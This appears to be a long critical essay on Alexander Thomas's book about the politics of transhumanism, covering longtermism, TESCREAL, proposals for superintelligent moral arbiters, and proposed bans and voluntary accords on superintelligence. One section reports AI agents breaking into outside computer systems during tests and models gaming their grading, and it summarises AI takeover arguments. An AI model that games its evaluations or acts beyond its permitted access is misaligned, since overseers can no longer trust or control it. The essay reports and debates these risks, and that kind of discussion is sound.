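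These qualifications show that Bostrom isn't indifferent to atrocity, but they don't fully answer Thomas, who worries about what people might do with the idea. In the same paper, Bostrom argues that states should be ready to use force against a country that refuses to regulate a technology capable of destroying the biosphere, even if that country has attacked nobody. He adds that the force should be no greater than necessary and that the attackers might owe compensation. In 2013 he warned that people could use speculative talk of risk to excuse aggression or restrict civil liberties. Thomas would have given a fairer picture by quoting that warning, though it also confirms that the danger Thomas describes is real.

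Some longtermists share his concern. Thomas quotes Olle Häggström, who finds Bostrom's calculations too reminiscent of the old excuse that nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan answers Torres and defends effective altruists, whose movement uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Brennan reports that they talk of "getting off the crazy train" before an argument leads them to something monstrous, since a mistake in the argument is far more likely than a justified genocide. Brennan admits that they have trouble explaining why they stop where they do.

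Thomas reads Beckstead less carefully. He quotes a passage saying that saving lives in poor countries may affect the long-term future less than saving and improving lives in rich ones, because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers. After an ellipsis, the quotation continues, "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important". The ellipsis removes a sentence saying that the lives are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards. It also removes the words "it now seems more plausible to me that", which makes Beckstead's tentative claim look definite.

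Beckstead says elsewhere that he does not have great confidence in his thesis and that he is leaving questions of justice aside. He also adds "other things being equal", which Thomas does quote. In practice they are far from equal, because a donation usually saves far more lives in a poor country. Thomas says that longtermists have used this kind of reasoning to justify moving wealth from poor people to rich ones, but the passage doesn't recommend that. A paragraph in a dissertation also can't support the claim, which Thomas takes from Torres, that longtermists support white supremacist ideology. Thomas still has good reason to object to the passage, because even with the missing words restored, it makes the importance of saving someone depend partly on how productive that person's country is.

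### Who pays for the long view

Thomas follows the philosopher Alice Crary in arguing that longtermists take existing economic institutions for granted. Bostrom treats altruism as a scarce resource that people shouldn't waste on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Thomas sees this as the language of capitalism, and he finds support in the movement's history. MacAskill's organisation 80,000 Hours encouraged some people to earn a lot of money and give it away. The most famous person to follow this advice was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid a huge fraud. He had also spent more than $11 million in 2022 supporting a longtermist candidate for Congress.

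Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that 80,000 Hours has consistently advised against harmful jobs. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy also divide their money between present and future people. On climate change, which Thomas says longtermists downplay, Brennan cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-a-thousand chance that it causes extinction. For anyone who gives the far future enormous weight, even that risk would be reason to consider temporarily banning aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for a ban because they believe other threats are greater, so Brennan thinks the dispute is about facts. It is only partly about facts, because Thomas's complaint is also about values: he thinks nobody should treat billions of deaths as a low priority, whatever the chance of extinction.

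Bostrom does criticise markets in one respect. Safety from extinction benefits everyone, including people not yet born, so a company or country that pays for it gets back only a small part of the benefit. He concludes that markets will supply too little of this safety. This is close to Thomas's view that competition makes firms behave in ways that harm everyone. But Bostrom does not ask who owns the dangerous technologies or who profits from them, and a movement that relies on billionaires for funding has little incentive to do so.

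### TESCREAL

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideas they consider closely related: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early, libertarian form of transhumanism. Cosmism here means Ben Goertzel's version, and rationalism refers to a community the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the label as an explanation of why artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. Torres and Gebru trace the motive for pursuing that goal back to eugenics.

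Thomas uses the label to connect transhumanism to the companies now building AI. He says these companies and their investors are "steeped in transhumanist ideology", and notes that Elon Musk called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy". The label does help explain some odd alliances. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone, while Marc Andreessen thinks delaying AI causes deaths. Brennan points out that both nevertheless assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. An outsider would notice these shared assumptions, just as they would notice how much Democrats and Republicans have in common.

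Brennan objects that Torres infers a single creed from these shared assumptions, as if anyone who held one of the seven views held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to enhance anyone, and many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets. The same objection applies to Thomas, because his broad definition of transhumanism already groups together people who disagree. He can use the acronym to trace where an idea came from and who spread it. But to show that a company builds AI because of that idea, he would need evidence about the company's decisions, and his own account of competition gives a simpler explanation.

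### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Thomas quotes Crary's claim that longtermism "diverts attention from current misery". Many critics of the AI industry make a similar point about talk of machines that will save or destroy humanity. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this editorial.

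The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. All participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

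Headlines about catastrophe strengthened people's belief that AI could cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased the belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. The one contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

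This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about discrimination or lost jobs. But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. A government with limited time might still neglect one problem to work on another, or a foundation might move its grants, even if public concern didn't change. The article also reports only the effects of warnings, not those of promises of salvation, which might still distract people.

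Campaigners may have another reason to avoid talk of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such talk has failed to produce lasting public pressure to govern AI. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more in response to messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. If they are right, even people who fear extinction would win more public support by emphasising present injustice, as Thomas does.

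### AI takeover without the arithmetic

Much of the current fear of AI does not depend on Bostrom's calculations about future lives. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, examines two prominent warnings from that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. El Louadi, a sceptic, finds that their case has three steps, which are an intelligence explosion, the arrival of superintelligence and a lethal mismatch between its goals and ours. Critics can dispute each step, but no step requires counting unborn people. Brennan makes the same point about the motives of people who devote their careers to AI risk. They generally expect powerful AI within decades, and hardly any of them would do this work for a one-in-a-billion chance.

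The evidence has also become more concrete. In 2026 several leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real outside computer systems during tests. These incidents fall far short of a takeover, but they show that agents can do serious things their developers did not intend. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned publicly that AI systems could take over. One expert's warning can't settle how likely that is, but his reason for it is more informative. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This closely resembles the instrumentalism Thomas objects to in markets and in transhumanism.

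About eight billion people are alive today. If a takeover would kill them all, each percentage point of risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. So even if Thomas rejects everything Bostrom wrote about the Virgo Supercluster, he still has to answer Christiano.

Counting future lives makes a bigger difference to how long a delay would be worth accepting. Someone who counts all possible people, as Bostrom did in 2003, should accept a delay of millions of years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Bostrom saw that someone who counts only people who will exist anyway has to weigh that reduction in risk against the deaths from old age and disease that faster progress might prevent.

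## Superintelligent AI as moral judge, and who decides about AI

Deciding how long to delay a dangerous technology, and for whose sake, requires value judgments. Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligent AI will make such judgments better than people can, but Thomas thinks such an AI would be a dictator.

Thomas's argument is spread across several chapters of his book. It starts from the claim that people's values always depend on their time, place and position in society. There is no neutral "view from nowhere" that would let anyone, however intelligent, see what is right for everybody. A machine therefore can't discover universal values. It can only enforce the values somebody gives it, and the people best placed to do that are those who already have the money and power to build it. Their values would then govern everyone else, while the machine appeared impartial.

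Thomas believes that hoping for a superintelligence to work out what is good does harm even if nobody builds one, because it lets people put off arguing about the question themselves. In his 2025 article, he finds the same habit in Esfandiary's up-wingers, who looked to technology for a way out of political and ethical disputes. The "IQ fetishism" he complained of in his podcast interview, as AIhub reported, helps explain the hope's appeal, since if good moral judgement were only a matter of processing information, the best processor would be the best judge.

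### The God machine

Thomas's main example comes from Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who favour moral enhancement. Savulescu warns of a "Bermuda Triangle of Extinction" made up of radical technological power, liberal democracy and human moral nature. He argues that people evolved in small groups, so they care about those near them, distrust strangers and neglect the distant future. He thinks this moral nature explains the slow response to climate change and the persistence of extreme poverty, and that it becomes deadly once a single fanatic can make a biological weapon. He and Persson conclude that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, like fluoride in the water, because the people who most need it are the least likely to choose it. They would also give up the right to privacy so the state could watch for dangerous individuals.

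Thomas replies that Savulescu blames biology for behaviour that societies encourage. A competitive economy rewards greed and puts altruists at a disadvantage. The institutions that provided moral enhancement might be the same ones that caused much of the bad behaviour.

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), Savulescu and Persson imagine a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can alter them without anyone noticing. If somebody is about to commit murder, the machine changes their mind. It intervenes only to prevent great harm, injustice or other deeply immoral behaviour, not lesser wrongs such as petty lying. They use the story to ask whether people would lose any freedom worth having if they couldn't do terrible things. Thomas treats the machine as a proposal for an infallible judge and doesn't mention that it would intervene only in serious cases. He writes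 that the machine, together with surveillance and compulsory enhancement, would leave people "incapable of any agency to conduct moral decisions". This overstates the effect of the machine itself, which would leave people most of their decisions.

But somebody has to set the threshold. Some people think abortion is murder and others think forbidding it is a grave injustice, so the two groups would want the machine to prevent opposite acts. Thomas gives the example of antisocial personality disorder, which Savulescu names as a reason for surveillance. An authoritarian government might decide that street protesters have it.

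An AI that only gave advice would avoid much of this difficulty. In 2018 Savulescu and Alberto Giubilini proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that would work out what a person's own principles imply and leave the decision to that person. Thomas's charge of dictatorship doesn't apply to such an advisor, because nobody would have to obey it, but its designers could still influence many people.

### The freedom tag

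Thomas sees a similar wish for total control in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, but nobody knows whether the urn contains any, and nobody can put a ball back. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, for example, a tiny number of murderous people could destroy many cities, and police who responded only after an explosion would be little use.

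Bostrom then describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. Thomas says Bostrom is "deaf to the irony" of the name, but he is wrong. Bostrom explains in a note that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways somebody could use such a system.

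Thomas also writes that Bostrom "advocates" this world, which is too strong. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. He argues that if it does, worldwide surveillance and effective global governance would offer protection, and that this is a considerable reason in their favour. He also warns that the same tools could help a despotic regime protect itself from rebellion, and he doesn't recommend that anyone build the panopticon. But a government that wanted the tags for worse reasons could use his argument. The freedom tag is a better example of concentrated power than of a machine's moral authority, because the officers enforce rules that people have made.

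### Moloch and the "hail Mary"

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives a more interesting reason for wanting a superintelligent ruler. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay that many rationalists admire, he calls any competition that forces people to give up what they value "Moloch", after an ancient god who demanded child sacrifice.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out their profits. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, and if every owner runs one, each farm earns $700. But an owner who disconnects the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution, a gain of $299 whatever the others do. If all the owners disconnect their filters, they earn nothing.

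Thomas's Transcendent Conformity, in which competition makes enhancement compulsory, has the same structure. Alexander thinks that coordination is the only good reason competition hasn't already reduced everyone to subsistence, and that technological progress is making coordination harder. He therefore hopes for a superintelligence on humanity's side that would permanently suppress all competition, including competition for its own position. Thomas quotes Alexander's confession that he wants "to rule the universe", and his explanation that he means that humans, or something that respects them, should rule it. Thomas doesn't mention that Alexander was arguing against neoreactionaries, members of an antidemocratic movement, who thought that people should submit to these competitive forces.

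Thomas calls it magical thinking to expect technology to free people without social struggle. Another problem with Alexander's plan is that the superintelligence would have to come out of the competition it is supposed to end, and by his own account competitors sacrifice their values to win. A company racing to build the superintelligence first would be tempted to skip the work that might make it benevolent.

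The transhumanist historian Elise Bohan concedes that AI is to some degree "a hail Mary for humanity". She calls people "ape-brained meatsacks" who are unfit for the modern world, and she expects AI to take most of their jobs. According to Thomas, she rejects a universal basic income because almost half of people have an IQ below 100, and she doesn't trust them to decide what to do with their lives. She proposes better drugs and virtual worlds for them instead. But testers set the average IQ score at 100, so about half of people would fall below it however clever everyone became. Thomas can criticise Bohan's position without a theory of values, because she has already decided whose judgement counts.

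### Could a machine find the right values?

Many philosophers would reject Thomas's claim that there are no universal values to discover. Moral realists hold that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards this view, and 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards the opposite.

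Moral realists can agree that everyone reasons about ethics from a standpoint. Physicists have standpoints too, and that doesn't mean there are no facts about physics. Thomas grants that science makes progress but writes that ethics has no "truth" to discover. But he also denies being a relativist, and he agrees with Adorno that even if nobody knows what the absolute good is, "what the inhuman is we know very well indeed". If people everywhere can know that genocide is wrong, then at least one value doesn't depend much on their standpoint, and a machine might learn it.

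The political part of Thomas's argument holds even if the realists are right. If there were moral truths and a superintelligence had found them, people who disagreed with it would still have no obvious way to tell whether it was right or whether its makers had trained it to reach conclusions that suited them. Nobody could remove Alexander's superintelligence if it turned out to be wrong, the way voters in a democracy can remove a government. This seems a better reason to fear a machine judge than the claim that universal values don't exist, and it doesn't require Thomas to settle whether moral truths exist.

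Bostrom recognises the danger of imposing today's values on the future. In *Superintelligence* he points out that no ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Anyone who built their favourite theory into a powerful AI would probably make a mistake permanent. He therefore discusses "indirect normativity", in which programmers specify a method for finding values and leave the AI to carry it out. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act on those wishes where people agreed.

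This partly answers Thomas. Programmers who used the method would not simply write down their own opinions, and Yudkowsky hoped it would leave people less reason to fight over who builds the machine. But somebody still has to decide whose wishes to include, what counts as knowing more, and how much agreement is enough. Bostrom discusses the first of these questions, which more computing power cannot settle because the programmers have to answer it before the machine starts.

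If Thomas is right that moral views differ too deeply ever to converge, a machine that faithfully followed Yudkowsky's method would find little agreement to act on, so it would do very little and would hardly be a dictator. The danger would come from owners who wanted a machine that did more.

### How well the word "fascist" fits

Thomas finds "a fascist undertone" in the God machine, Alexander's superintelligence and Bohan's hail Mary. He says all three are dreams of a benevolent dictator enforcing universal values that do not exist. He relies on Dan McQuillan, a critic of AI, who says fascists set aside democracy and due process as a failed project and replace them with a more effective system of "targeted exclusion". He also cites Arshin Adib-Moghaddam, who writes that fascism trains people to submit to a leader without much questioning. Thomas sees similar submission in officials who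 accept the decisions of AI systems they can't understand, and compares it to the thoughtlessness that Hannah Arendt believed made the Nazi genocide possible.

McQuillan's description only partly fits the God machine. The machine takes some moral decisions away from people, but it protects everyone and excludes nobody, and the same is true of the superintelligence Alexander hopes for. Fascists have also been fierce nationalists, so a ruler who enforces the same values for all humanity is not a typical fascist. "Authoritarian" describes these ideas better, and Thomas uses that word in his 2025 article for the politics of the up wing.

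The stronger word is easier to defend when applied to Curtis Yarvin, a leading neoreactionary discussed in the same chapter, who wants to break up democracies into small states run by chief executives or monarchs. He wrote that the most profitable thing to do with unproductive residents would be to turn them into biodiesel, then offered a "humane alternative to genocide": keeping them in permanent solitary confinement with virtual reality. Thomas says that Bohan's virtual worlds echo this. The resemblance is uncomfortable, but in the passages Thomas quotes, Bohan is offering people without work an escape rather than proposing to imprison them.

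### What Thomas would put in the machine's place

Thomas and Alexander largely agree about what competition does, so Thomas needs some other way to control it. In his last two chapters, he proposes an ethics he calls "Virtual Relational Anthropaporia". "Relational" means that people exist only through their relations with other people, other species and machines, and should treat them with compassion. "Virtual" extends this concern to the future. "Anthropaporia" combines the Greek word for a human being with "aporia", an unresolved contradiction. Adorno and Max Horkheimer argued that people can't be free without reason, but that reason always carries a tendency towards domination. Thomas wants anyone who reasons about humanity's future to keep this contradiction in mind.

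Thomas doesn't think compassion is enough by itself. The transhumanist David Pearce wants to abolish suffering in all sentient beings, and has said he would press a button that destroyed all sentient life, because this would end suffering. Thomas calls the act inhuman and blames the arrogance of a single judge who adds up everyone's pain and acts on the total. His own ethics therefore requires humility, openness to other views and precaution with new technology. He follows Adorno in defining progress, for now, as "the prevention and avoidance of total catastrophe".

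This brings him closer to Bostrom than he acknowledges. In 2002 Bostrom proposed, as a rule of thumb, that people should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Both men prioritise preventing the worst outcome over achieving the best one. But Bostrom's OK outcome must keep posthumanity possible, while Thomas is more afraid of what people would do to one another to reach it.

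Thomas wants a society whose rewards allow compassion to flourish, but he doesn't name a law, treaty or institution that would create one, so a fish farmer couldn't learn from him how to stop the others from cheating. Szczęch (2025), in *Alexander Thomas, The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, admires much of the book but finds its ending disappointing because, he says, Thomas describes his ethics of the future in only a few general statements and offers no concrete alternative.

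Szczęch also thinks Thomas's ethics could be self-defeating. If a decision must consider the interests of every connected being, human or not, people may be unable to decide anything. They might then turn to a single moral arbiter, either God or an AI that can process far more information than they can. In that case Thomas's pluralism would lead back to the God machine. He could avoid this by saying how people should decide when they can't agree, for instance by a vote that a later vote can reverse, but his ethics contains no such procedure.

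Szczęch also objects that the book generalises from American capitalism, although the European Union regulates online platforms and AI, and open-source developers provide some counterweight to the large firms. If Szczęch is right, governments can restrain competition by ordinary political means, without a superintelligence or the abolition of markets. Thomas would then have to soften his claim that transhumanist values are unrealisable under advanced capitalism, but he would have an answer to Alexander.

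The book's other reviewer, Rojas-Cortés (2024), does not share these doubts. In *Thomas, A. (2024). The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, he praises Thomas for criticising transhumanism without defending a fixed human nature. He also goes further than Thomas, writing that the ideologues of advanced capitalism have "systematized" genocide. Thomas writes more carefully of latent tendencies that could lead to it.

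### Public consent, a ban and a voluntary accord

Alexander's essay supports Thomas's claim that stories about superintelligence push democracy aside, since nobody would vote on anything important under a ruler that had suppressed all competition. The claim is much less true of people who campaign against building superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with roots in the existential-risk movement, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon.

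The statement turns the precaution that Thomas recommends into a demand that a legislature could adopt. It also comes partly from people whose ideas he regards as a threat to democracy. "Public buy-in" could mean a referendum, a vote in one country's legislature or a good result in an opinion poll, which would give the public very different amounts of power. A company might also meet both conditions with a safe and popular superintelligence and then keep the profits and control for itself, which Thomas would still object to.

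In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the American Congress. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and the article's headline suggests that it is hard to draft a ban that doesn't also cover existing systems. But Thomas's account of competition calls for this sort of coordination. A company that wants to be careful loses less if the law binds its American rivals too, although rivals abroad could carry on.

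The White House took a softer approach with the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In Alexander's fish farm example, the owners also sign a voluntary pact, which fails once one of them refuses to run his filter and the others see how much he is earning. Auditors may make cheating easier to detect, but companies can still withdraw from a voluntary accord. Voters elected one of the people who negotiated the accord, but the public had no other part in it.

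James O'Sullivan makes a case similar to Thomas's in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema. He argues that predictions of an all-powerful machine are a way of exercising power now, because they give authority to the people who claim they can manage it. The accord fits this description fairly well, since the companies building the technology helped set the terms of their own supervision. The Sanders bill doesn't, because its sponsors take superintelligence seriously enough to want to ban it and want Congress to make that decision.
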